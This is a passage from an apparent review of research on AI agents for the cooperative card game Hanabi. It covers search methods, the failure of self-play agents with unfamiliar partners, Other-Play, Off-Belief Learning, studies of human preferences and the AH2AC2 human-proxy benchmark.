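V is the average score, T the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of possible moves and N the number of simulations for each decision. The blueprint's own move is always one of the options, so the search can do harm only when errors in the estimates make a worse move look better. These errors shrink as N grows, but the bound is very loose in practice. With 65 turns, 25 points and 20 moves, guaranteeing a loss of less than one point takes more than four billion simulations per decision, whereas the one-player search used about 150,000 in a whole game. The evidence that search helps with a realistic number of simulations comes from the experiments.

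The theorem also doesn't guarantee an optimal strategy. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) points out that SPARTA fails in some small games. For example, a player searching alone can't introduce a new signal, because the partner will still interpret it according to the blueprint.

If two players search independently, each wrongly assumes that the other is following the blueprint. In the version where both can search, they must therefore share the search procedure as well as the blueprint, including the random numbers the search uses. Each player then recalculates what the other would have done for every hand the other might have seen. There can be nearly 10 million of these hands at the start of a two-player game, so the players agree on a limit and return to the blueprint when the calculation would exceed it. Later hints often rule out enough hands for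 the players to go back and do the calculation for an earlier turn.

The table shows average two-player scores with and without search.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (handwritten) | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| SAD (learned) | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With both players searching, the SAD team got a perfect score in 75.5 percent of games, up from 56.1 percent without search. SmartBot with one searching player also outscored SAD without search, so adding search to the handwritten strategy raised its score by more than the gap between it and the learned one. But with SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about two hours of processor time with one player searching and 90 hours with both.

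Search also improved the hat code. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists WTFWThat with SPARTA as the record holder for larger teams, scoring 24.83 points with three players, 24.96 with four and 24.94 with five.

### How close these scores are to the maximum

No strategy can average a perfect 25 points, because some shuffles of the deck make that score impossible. In a thesis, Van den Bergh (2015) studied which shuffles these are and compared the problem to Klondike solitaire, where some deals can't be won. For example, if the last three cards in a two-player deck are the three red 1s, only two cards are left when a player draws the first of them. The team can play the red 1 and red 2 while drawing those two cards. Each player then has one final turn, so they can play the red 3 and red 4 but not the red 5. The team therefore can't score more than 24, even if both players know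 every card.

Some of the 0.39 points between 24.61 and 25 are out of reach, but it isn't clear how many, because according to Lerer and colleagues nobody knows the highest possible average. A later search method, in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), averaged 24.62, an improvement well within the margin of error. It clearly beat SPARTA only in a harder variant of the game, probably because the blueprint policy for the ordinary two-player game was already so strong.

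Comparisons with people are also uncertain. Highly experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that top pairs might get a perfect score in 60 to 70 percent of two-player games when they aim for one. This would put SPARTA ahead, but the figure comes from conversations rather than game records.

### What happened when agents swapped partners

The members of all these teams shared a strategy. Bard and colleagues also tested teams whose members did not. They took the ten best ACHA agents from separate training runs and the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 two-player games. With copies of themselves, the agents averaged between 20.52 and 22.84 points. The 55 mismatched pairs averaged between 0.00 and 3.43, and the mean across those pairs was about 1. The scores of four of the ACHA agents are typical:

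| | Agent 1 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 22.84 | 2.03 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| **Agent 4** | 2.03 | 21.72 | 3.43 | 0.04 |
| **Agent 5** | 1.42 | 3.43 | 21.24 | 0.02 |
| **Agent 8** | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 20.70 |

Agents 4 and 5 were the best mismatched pair. In four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another, average scores ranged from 0.01 to 7.28.

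These numbers look especially bad because the strict scoring rule gives zero to any team that loses all its lives, however many cards it has played. An average near zero therefore means that the team nearly always lost all its lives, not that it played few cards. Bard and colleagues noted that the choice of rule matters a great deal for teams of strangers. Even so, teams that nearly always lose all three lives are clearly misreading each other.

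The agents failed because they had made different arbitrary choices between equally good codes. In the hat code, for example, suppose one team uses the numbering described earlier and another uses colour hints for 0 to 3 and number hints for 4 to 7. Both teams will have the same average score. But if a player from the first team joins four partners from the second and gives the colour hint that was supposed to mean 6, the partners read it as 2. All their results are off by four, which turns every "play" into a "discard" of the same card, and every "discard" into a "play". The first partner discards the third card instead of playing it, and the second partner plays the second card instead of discarding it.

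There are 40,320 ways to match eight kinds of hint with eight numbers, and all of them work equally well if the whole team uses the same one. Learned codes are arbitrary in the same way. The rules of Hanabi treat the five colours alike, so BAD could just as well have used blue and white hints to mean "play your newest card". The colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, and swapping them throughout a strategy leaves its self-play score unchanged. Which version an agent learns depends on random events early in its training.

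A self-play score therefore doesn't measure whether a stranger would understand a program's conventions. David Wu remarked that these could in principle change completely with the turn number, in a cycle of three turns. People would find that extremely hard to follow, but a team of programs could still score highly. Wu found BAD's actual conventions mostly consistent and sensible.

The 2019 table covers only ACHA and Rainbow, so it doesn't show how poorly BAD, SAD or SPARTA would play with unfamiliar partners. But SPARTA has an additional weakness, because its update rule assumes that the partner is following the blueprint. If the partner makes a move that the blueprint would not make in any situation SPARTA considers possible, the rule multiplies every probability by zero and leaves no possible situation. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) warns that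 even a slight deviation can cause this. Bard and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they paired SmartBot with ACHA agents, which made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible. SmartBot crashed, and the teams scored zero even after simple fixes.

The theorem about SPARTA doesn't help here either, since it compares the search with the blueprint only when the other players follow the agreed procedure. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues judged in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) that significant progress in Hanabi had been mostly confined to self-play. Researchers have since developed training methods meant to make agents less dependent on arbitrary codes.

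### What a self-play score does measure

A high self-play score is still an achievement, because the team has to find a joint strategy in which every player's signals fit every other player's responses. In games of this general type, finding the best joint strategy can take exponential time in the worst case, even when one designer chooses every player's strategy. The ACHA agents often got stuck in bad equilibria, although they only had to coordinate with copies of themselves.

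The score also measures how efficiently a team communicates through the limited hints the rules allow. With five players, WTFWThat averaged 4.64 points more than SmartBot, whose conventions are closer to those of human players. Both could give the same hints, so the difference shows roughly how much a team can gain by agreeing on a code designed for machines.

These abilities are useful when one designer controls every player. Lerer and colleagues gave as examples self-driving cars made by a single company and factory robots working as a team. Such a team can use an arbitrary code because the engineers can install the same one in every machine.

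Even one company's cars might not meet that condition. If the company retrained its cars from scratch and updated only half of them, the old and new cars could be in the same position as two agents from separate ACHA runs. The cars would also share the road with other companies' vehicles and with human drivers, who never agreed to the code. Lerer and colleagues left search with an imperfect model of one's partners to future work.

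## Training Hanabi agents to play with unfamiliar partners

In 2020, a group at Facebook AI Research that included three of SPARTA's developers changed the training to make agents less likely to develop arbitrary codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with a game much simpler than Hanabi.

### The lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players can't talk beforehand and have no shared names for the levers, so they can't both plan to pull "the third from the left".

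In self-play, two agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0. Agents from another training run may settle on a different one, so two agents from different runs match with a probability of 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. Two strangers would earn 0.9 by both pulling the 0.9 lever, the only one both can single out from the description of the game. Self-play never chooses this lever because it pays less than the others.

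Other-Play leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever by changing what they maximize in training:

Self-play: maximize J(π¹, π²)

Other-Play: maximize the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ

As before, J is the team's average score, and π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies. Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its situations and moves that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. If both players plan to pull the same one of these levers, reshuffling the second player's labels makes that player equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the team's average score is 1/9. Reshuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, so a plan to pull it still averages 0.9.

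Hu and colleagues proved that a team's Other-Play score equals the score it would get if each player independently relabelled the game at random. The training score therefore predicts how well an agent would do with an unfamiliar partner that had learned the same strategy under different labels.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

For Hanabi, the researchers used the 120 rearrangements of the five colours as the symmetries. In each training game, each agent sees the colours through its own random rearrangement, so one player's "red" may reach the other as "blue". The agents therefore can't use a code like the Bayesian Action Decoder's, in which "red" or "yellow" means that the newest card is playable. Number hints still work because the numbers are not rearranged, since swapping them would change the order in which players have to build the stacks. In later experiments, Other-Play agents consistently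 learned to use number hints to tell a partner which card to play.

The researchers added Other-Play to SAD, with and without an extra task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or not certain to be either. They trained 12 agents for each combination, three with each of four network designs. They tested every pair of agents within each group, so the cross-play partners in this table were trained by the same method.

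| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly improved cross-play scores. The prediction task alone helped even more, probably because it encourages agents to act on literal information. A few bad agents accounted for some of the remaining difference. Without the worst agent in each group, the prediction task scored 21.09 alone and 22.49 when combined with Other-Play.

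The results of Other-Play also depended on the design of the network. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while the more complicated ones learned several different strategies. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours doesn't discourage this code, because the hint means the same thing whichever colour the player names.

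### Ties that symmetry cannot break

Other-Play requires a programmer to supply the game's symmetries, and everyone who uses it has to supply the same ones. This is easy for Hanabi's colours, but finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard in general, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*.

Even a complete list of symmetries may not be enough. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a two-round game. In each round, the players each pull one of two levers, earning 1 point if they pull the same lever and losing 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

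In the first round, the players can only choose at random, so they score 0 on average. If they don't match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their choice in the second round or both switch, and either plan earns an average of 0.5 over the whole game. But if one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and their average falls to −0.5. Other-Play gives both plans the same score, and in the researchers' experiments separate runs learned different ones.

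Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 teams and keeps the one that scores highest on an arbitrary function that all the designers share. Agents chosen this way came close to the best possible cross-play score in two small lever games. However, agreeing on an arbitrary function is the kind of advance arrangement that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may agree on the general idea of a training method but not on code, settings or random seeds.

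Treutlein and colleagues also suggested that ties like these might explain why Other-Play without the prediction task scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. The fifth-card code shows that Other-Play can fail to rule out incompatible strategies in Hanabi, but the researchers didn't test their explanation in that game.

### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, kept agents from inventing arbitrary codes by fixing in advance how they interpret past moves.

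An agent trained by this method makes two different assumptions about the players. When it works out what the hidden cards might be, it assumes that everyone has followed a fixed starting strategy, π₀, up to now. When it chooses a move, it assumes that everyone will follow the new strategy, π₁, from now on. The value of its position is therefore:

V(h) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) × V₁(s)

Here h is what the player has seen, s is a possible full state of the game including the hidden cards, and V₁(s) is the average score from s if everyone follows π₁. The sum covers all possible states.

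At the first level, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player's choice of hint has nothing to do with whether a card is playable, so the agent can infer only which cards are red from a "red" hint. But training assumes that the agent's partner will use such facts sensibly later, so the agent still learns to give helpful hints.

The researchers illustrated this with another small game. Only Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light, end the game for a reward of 1, or take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop for a reward of 0.5.

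Self-play agents learn a code for the light and earn 10 with their own partners, but with partners from other runs they earn 10 only about half the time and otherwise lose 10. In Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as a random signal, so a guess would earn him 0 on average and he would take the 0.5 instead. Alice therefore does better by removing the barrier, and they earn 10 − 5 = 5 even if they come from different runs. In Alice's place, an agent trained only to be the best partner for a random player ends the game for 1, because it expects Bob's later choices to be random too.

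Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁. On the last turn, π₀ determines the probabilities of the hidden cards, and these determine the value of each move. The agent then picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(value/T), where T is a small positive number chosen in advance. These move probabilities determine the values on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. Designers don't have to list the symmetries, but they do have to choose the same π₀ and T.

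The argument relies on players taking turns. If both move at once and the game then ends, there is no past to reinterpret, and Off-Belief Learning is the same as self-play. The two drivers from the first section could then end up on different sides of the road. Ordering the moves gives a unique answer, but it can be a poor one. In the lever game, suppose the second player can't see the first player's choice. Assuming that choice was random, the second player values each of the nine better levers at 0.1 and the other at 0.09. If T is close to zero, the second player chooses about evenly among the nine, and the first player can't do better than choose among them as well. Together they average about 0.11, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play.

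The method can also reintroduce conventions step by step. Level 2 uses the level 1 strategy as its π₀, so the agent treats past hints as coming from a player who was trying to share useful facts. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and the researchers trained four levels. At each level, they first trained a network on games played with the previous strategy to predict a player's hidden hand. They then trained the agent by simulating its move and its partner's reply with a hand drawn from these predictions instead of the real one.

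### Agreement within a method and failure outside it

Hu and colleagues tested the agents in two-player Hanabi under the strict rule, with several kinds of partners. The third column of scores is for games with an Other-Play agent that uses number hints to tell its partner which card to play. The fourth is for games with a similar agent that uses colour hints, because the researchers rewarded it for giving them early in training. The last column is for games with a human proxy, a program trained on records of human games. Each K-level agent learns to be the best partner for the agent one level below it.

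| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With number-hint agent | With colour-hint agent | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
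| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score suggests that a team can average almost 21 points without any conventions. These agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60 percent of the cards they played.

By level 4, agents from separate runs scored almost as well together as with their own partners. But they scored about nine points lower with the number-hint agent, and did worse with it than level 2 agents had. The drop was larger for Other-Play agents, which averaged 21.77 with each other and 4.05 with the colour-hint agent. They averaged 22.81 with the number-hint agent, but this is weak evidence of how they play with unfamiliar partners, because that agent came from one of the same five Other-Play runs.

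Off-Belief Learning still did much better than Other-Play with the human proxy. It may have lost some points there because the proxy isn't a strong player. In three-player games, a team of proxies averaged 17.46, while the best Off-Belief level averaged 14.09 with proxies and Other-Play averaged 12.18. Cui and colleagues later trained all the levels of k-level reasoning at the same time and got competitive results, both when pairing agents from separate training runs and when pairing agents with a human proxy.

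### Learning a partner's habits over many games

An agent that starts badly with a stranger might improve as they play more games. To measure this, Nekoei and colleagues defined adaptation regret, which adds up the points a team misses while one member learns:

Regret after T games = T × 25 − total score in those games

A team that averages 10 points over 100 games has a regret of 1,500. The researchers took agents trained by several methods and let each continue training with five fixed partners, one partner at a time.

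Agents that had done well at zero-shot coordination were still slow to learn. With the most varied set of partners, Off-Belief agents and ordinary self-play agents started at about the same score. The self-play agents were ahead after 20,000 games, and the Off-Belief agents overtook them only after about 200,000. Agents trained with Other-Play adapted less well than the same kinds of agent trained without it. Changing settings such as the learning rate and the number of past games kept in memory helped a good deal, but every method still needed at least thousands of games.

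None of these agents had been trained to adapt quickly, and they all learned through the usual slow updates to their networks. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a program designed to recognize a partner's conventions could do. It does show that the methods that were best at zero-shot coordination didn't also produce agents that adapt quickly.

### Different seeds and different implementations

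Most of the cross-play scores above come from repeated runs of one group's code, which is a weaker test than the one Treutlein and colleagues proposed. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Yokai experiment described in the first section. Other-Play agents did about as well with partners from other variants of the program as with those from their own.

The variants differed in details that two programmers might well choose differently, such as the type of network, its starting weights, the number of layers and whether the learning rate fell over time. The researchers trained each variant eight times. When agents from different variants played together, the 95 percent confidence interval for their average score was 4.75 to 4.94, compared with 4.61 to 5.17 for agents from the same variant, so any difference was probably small. Several runs per variant were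 necessary because three of the eight runs of one variant produced much weaker agents than the others.

One team wrote all the variants, though, and in the 2020 Hanabi experiments the network's design did affect how well Other-Play agents cooperated.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) examines another training setting, the size of a common bonus that rewards agents for keeping their choices random. The paper proves that, in a simplified form of learning, a large enough bonus makes every run arrive at the same strategy, which treats symmetrical options alike. Agents trained with a large bonus play too randomly, but they often recover the lost points if they always choose their preferred move after training. In Hanabi, this approach gave the best cross-play score yet between separate runs of one method. The paper also describes games in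 which the bonus can't produce the best symmetrical strategy.

By 2026, separately trained copies of one method could play two-player Hanabi together almost as well as agents that had trained together, but this did not mean they could play with other partners.

### Describing the game in words

In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary self-play but changed how they represented the game to the agent. Earlier agents read the state of the game as a long string of bits and chose from a fixed list of moves. The string and the list both change with the number of players, so an agent trained for two players couldn't play a three-player game.

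The R3D2 agent reads a written description of the game and of each legal move, such as "reveal blue to player 2". A small pretrained language model turns each text into numbers, and the network combines those for the game with those for a move to estimate the move's value. An extra player only adds a few lines of text and more moves to evaluate.

The researchers could therefore mix agents that had trained for different team sizes. For example, a four-player team could combine agents trained in four-player games with agents trained in two-player games. These mixed teams often played well together. The researchers also trained a version on all team sizes from two to five players. It was competitive at every size, with no more training than the single-size agents had.

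R3D2 agents from separate runs scored about as well together as with the partners they trained with, which no Hanabi agents trained by plain self-play had done before. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this partly to describing positions in text, where two positions that differ only in colour differ by only a few words. But an agent that read text and chose from a fixed list of moves did worse in cross-play than R3D2, so text alone wasn't enough.

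Among partners trained by other methods, R3D2 scored highest with Off-Belief agents. It also scored higher than Off-Belief agents did when paired with ordinary self-play or Other-Play agents, which suggests it was more flexible. These comparisons covered only two-player games and three training runs per method. In games with more players, the single-size R3D2 agents stayed above 15 points with partners from other training runs, but scored somewhat lower in self-play than the specialized agents.

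### Training for an unreliable partner

A different approach is to prepare an agent for a partner who doesn't behave as expected. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, gave each agent an imaginary adversary that takes the partner's place during training. The adversary tries to lower the agent's score but pays a penalty for straying from what the real partner would do. The agent maximizes:

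min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, y) ]

Here x is the agent's strategy, y is the partner's real strategy, and p is the adversary's strategy. U is the average score, and KL measures how far p is from y. A larger τ reduces the penalty for p differing from y, so the agent has to be more cautious.

Suppose one move scores 20 if the partner responds as usual, which happens 90 percent of the time, and 0 otherwise. Another move always scores 16. An agent trained the ordinary way chooses the first, which averages 18. With τ at 0.1, the first move is worth about 15.1 under the formula, so the agent chooses the second.

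Qu and colleagues' theory mostly concerns free-riding, where one agent avoids effort by leaving work to another. They proved that enough risk aversion limits free-riding in certain games. In a cooking game that penalized each agent for its own movement, ordinary agents learned to let their partners do the work, but risk-averse agents did not. Tuning the randomness bonus didn't solve the problem in that game. The free-riding theory has little bearing on Hanabi, where no player is individually penalized for effort.

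Their Hanabi test used two- and four-player games with a reduced deck of three colours and three numbers. They trained ten agents with the method and ten without it, and each pairing played 50 games. Both kinds of agent scored lower with partners from other runs than with their own, but the risk-averse agents' scores fell less. The researchers set τ at only 0.01 for Hanabi, compared with 10 or 20 in their other games. In the example above, this setting would lower the value of the risky move from 18 to about 17.8, and the agent would still choose it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from caution and how much from practising with a second, separately trained partner.

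## Hanabi agents paired with people

Most of the agents described so far played only with other programs. Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with a small group of people, and it averaged 15.8 points, compared with 9.2 for a SAD agent that had the prediction task but not Other-Play. However, each person played only one game with each agent, and the games used only two shuffles of the deck. Siu, Peña and colleagues, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ran a longer comparison for *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021) and also asked the players what they thought of the agents.

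### A rule-based partner and a learned one

The researchers chose the handwritten program SmartBot and an Other-Play agent. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more, because its training had prepared it for unfamiliar partners. SmartBot's rules are designed for play with another SmartBot.

The 29 participants each played a practice game, then three two-player games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and did not reveal which agent was which. After every game, participants rated statements such as "I do not trust the agent" from 1 to 7, and at the end they compared the two agents directly. Sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

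The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good partners, since a difference of a point or two could easily go undetected in 87 games with each. Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, probably because people were learning.

The ratings differed much more clearly. Participants preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and understood the game better. They were split only on mental workload. Comments suggested that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

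Most of the dislike of Other-Play came from experienced players, the nineteen participants who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7. They rated Other-Play much lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than did the ten novices, who rated their experience at 5 or below. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings.

Some people preferred the partner they had scored fewer points with. The table shows the three participants who reached 24 in a game with Other-Play, and the participant with the highest combined score. The totals cover three games, so the maximum is 75. In the last column, 7 is the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

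| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 68 | 54 | 6 |
| **6** | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| **19** | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| **20** | 70 | 35 | 7 |

These four aren't typical, since three of them are in the table because they did well with Other-Play. But they show that a good score wasn't enough to make people like a partner.

Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play relies on partners who have also trained for zero-shot coordination, whereas human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards. Some Other-Play agents also still use arbitrary codes that a person could decipher only after watching many games. Experts may struggle most because they rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is less useful with an unpredictable partner.

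The study compared only one handwritten program with one learned agent, so it can't show that people prefer handwritten programs to learned ones in general. The participants may have just disliked the habits of that particular learned agent.

### Predicting which partners people like

The same group followed up with *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025), a study with eight agents and 241 participants. They asked whether a developer could predict people's opinions of an agent without having anyone play with it.

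The researchers first measured each agent's behaviour in games between programs, using task performance, such as scores, and quantities from information theory and game theory. People then played with the agents and rated them as teammates. During the game, they could press a button to mark a move they found questionable. Finally, the researchers checked which measurements correlated with the ratings.

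The score a person and an agent achieved together predicted people's preferences less well than several more obscure measures did. These included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and a game-theoretic measure of how far its strategy dominated the others.

People gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which limits what an agent infers from past moves. This is strong evidence against reading the 2021 result as a general dislike of learned agents. It also suggests that cross-play between programs gives some indication of how people will respond to an agent, although separately trained Other-Play agents scored very well with each other and still annoyed experienced players.

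The correlations are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for setting a training target. Eight agents provide only eight values of each measured property, no matter how many people take part, and agents that differ in one property usually differ in others too. If a developer rewarded an agent for a particular level of variety in its actions, the agent might learn that variety but lack whatever people liked about the original eight.

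*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) had people choose between pairs of AI partners in a different cooperative game, which scored the person and the AI separately. Neither score had a noteworthy effect on their choices. People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and they disliked being outscored by the AI more than outscoring it. Hanabi has no individual scores, so this explanation can't carry over directly, but in both games points alone were a poor guide to which partners people wanted.

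### A standard test with simulated people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and other researchers can't repeat them exactly. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues presented the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which replaces people with programs that stand in for them, called human proxies. Earlier Hanabi researchers had also used proxies but had kept them and their data private. The new challenge lets anybody test an agent with the same partners.

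The records covered 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the site hanab.live. The researchers first trained networks to imitate the players by predicting a player's next move from everything that player had seen and done so far in the game.

Networks trained only by imitation were unreliable when they played with copies of themselves. The two-player versions lost all their lives in 11 and 18 percent of games, and the three-player versions in 76 and 66 percent. A network that makes a small mistake can reach a position unlike any in the human games, where it has no good example to follow.

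The second stage therefore let the networks practise by trial and error, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimized:

L = (1 − λ) × L_IPPO + λ × KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP)

L_IPPO is the usual loss for a standard reinforcement learning method, which improves the score. π_BC is the imitating network from the first stage, π_HP is the proxy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL measures how far the proxy's move probabilities are from the imitator's:

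KL = Σ π_BC(a) × ln[ π_BC(a) / π_HP(a) ]

The sum covers every possible move a. Suppose the imitator gives a hint 70 percent of the time in some position and otherwise discards. If the proxy does each half the time, the penalty term is about 0.08. If the proxy hints only 10 percent of the time, the term is about 1.03, more than 12 times as large. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the proxy adjusts how often it makes each move, but large when it abandons a move that people often make.

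The researchers used λ values of 0.2 and 0.3 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones. The finished proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points in two-player self-play and 20.88 and 21.21 in three-player self-play. Each of the four proxies lost all its lives in less than 0.5% of games.

The proxies also stayed fairly close to the human records. On two-player games held back from training, their top-ranked move matched the person's 63 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the imitators. The person's move was among the proxies' top four 95 percent of the time. With three players, the proxies matched the person's move 44 percent of the time and the imitators 51 percent. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

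In a further experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by training agents with different values of λ, starting from a single two-player imitator. With no penalty, the agent never scored zero in 5,000 self-play games, but it matched only 33 percent of human moves and played badly with the imitator. With λ at 0.2, it matched 63 percent and still never scored zero. With λ at 0.7, it matched 67 percent but lost all its lives in 113 games.

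### Results with the human proxies

The researchers published 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They kept the rest private. The proxies run on the researchers' server so that entrants can't train against them. An entrant registers in advance and receives a key for a single evaluation of 1,000 games at each team size. In three-player games, the entrant's agent sometimes fills two of the seats. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts human moves in unpublished games.

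The researchers tested nine baselines:

- The Off-Belief agent was a ready-made level 4 agent, available only for two players.
- The imitator learned only from the public games.
- Another agent added practice with the penalty, following the same recipe as the proxies but with much less data.
- The "best response" agent trained as a partner for an imitator.
- Fictitious Co-Play trained with 36 self-play agents, using four versions of each from different points in their training.
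- Other-Play and ordinary self-play used no human games.
- DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before answering, played without any Hanabi training. One version received a description of the basic H-group conventions, and the other did not.

The table gives average scores with the proxies, followed by medians in brackets. The last two rows are reference points that used the private data.

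| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best response to imitator | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Imitation, then practice with penalty | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
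| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Imitation only | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| *Human proxies* | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |
| *Best response, all data* | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

The best two-player agent was trained without any human games. The public games were evidently too few for the methods that relied on them. Access to the full dataset raised the best-response agent's score by about three points in two-player games and seven in three-player games.

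The medians show that many agents had both good games and disastrous ones, which score zero under the strict rule used here. Other-Play's two-player median was 19, so the worse half of its games must have averaged less than nine points.

DeepSeek-R1's results are less certain than the others because it played only 100 games. Its three-player lead of 0.59 points over the next agent is too small to mean much. The prompt printed in the paper also swaps the token counts, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, although it says elsewhere that the third lost life ends the game. If the model received that wording during the test, its rules were contradictory.

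Predicting people's moves and cooperating with them were different skills. The imitator did best of any baseline on the prediction test, giving the human's actual move a typical probability of about 42 percent, but it was the worst partner. The best-response agent was the second-best two-player partner, yet it gave the human's move a typical probability of only about 0.002 percent. An agent can evidently respond well to a partner's moves without choosing the moves the partner would have chosen.

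The researchers' post announcing the challenge, AH2AC2, presents these results as the initial leaderboard and refers readers to the challenge's website for later entries.

### Whether the proxies represent people

All the games used to train the proxies follow the H-group conventions. A good score with the proxies could therefore mean only that an agent plays well with one community of enthusiasts, who have studied how to read each other's hints.

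Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-group system is a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy. They say people learn these techniques gradually, combine them and adapt them to their partners' strength, so the records contain a variety of styles. They conclude that relying on H-group games does not overly limit the proxies' variety.

This reasonably answers the worry that every proxy plays the same way, but it doesn't cover people who have never learned any of these techniques. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, caution that hanab.live games are not a sample of casual play and probably show unusually heavy use of conventions.

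Their own results suggest how much a shared background can matter. They calculated how often a played card should fail if the player used only the literal content of hints and the visible cards. In two-player hanab.live games, cards that no hint had pointed to should have failed 68.5 percent of the time but failed only 22.3 percent. In an older collection of games between people and rule-based agents, such cards should have failed 72.2 percent of the time but failed 84.3 percent. The two collections involved different people, so the partner may not account for the whole difference. Still, a newcomer would probably struggle with a partner who expected them to play a card that no hint had pointed to.

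Scores also depend heavily on the choice of proxy. A level 4 Off-Belief agent averaged 21.04 with these proxies, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported 16.76 for the same method with an earlier proxy. The new proxies' extra training probably explains part of the gap, since any agent scores higher with a partner that rarely blunders.

The proxies also don't learn from one game to the next, though they can react to unexpected moves within a game. The people in the 2021 experiment improved over a single session. A proxy also can't report that it has stopped trusting its partner. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the real test of their proxies is to have people play with them, which they leave to future work.

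### Why human skill is hard to measure

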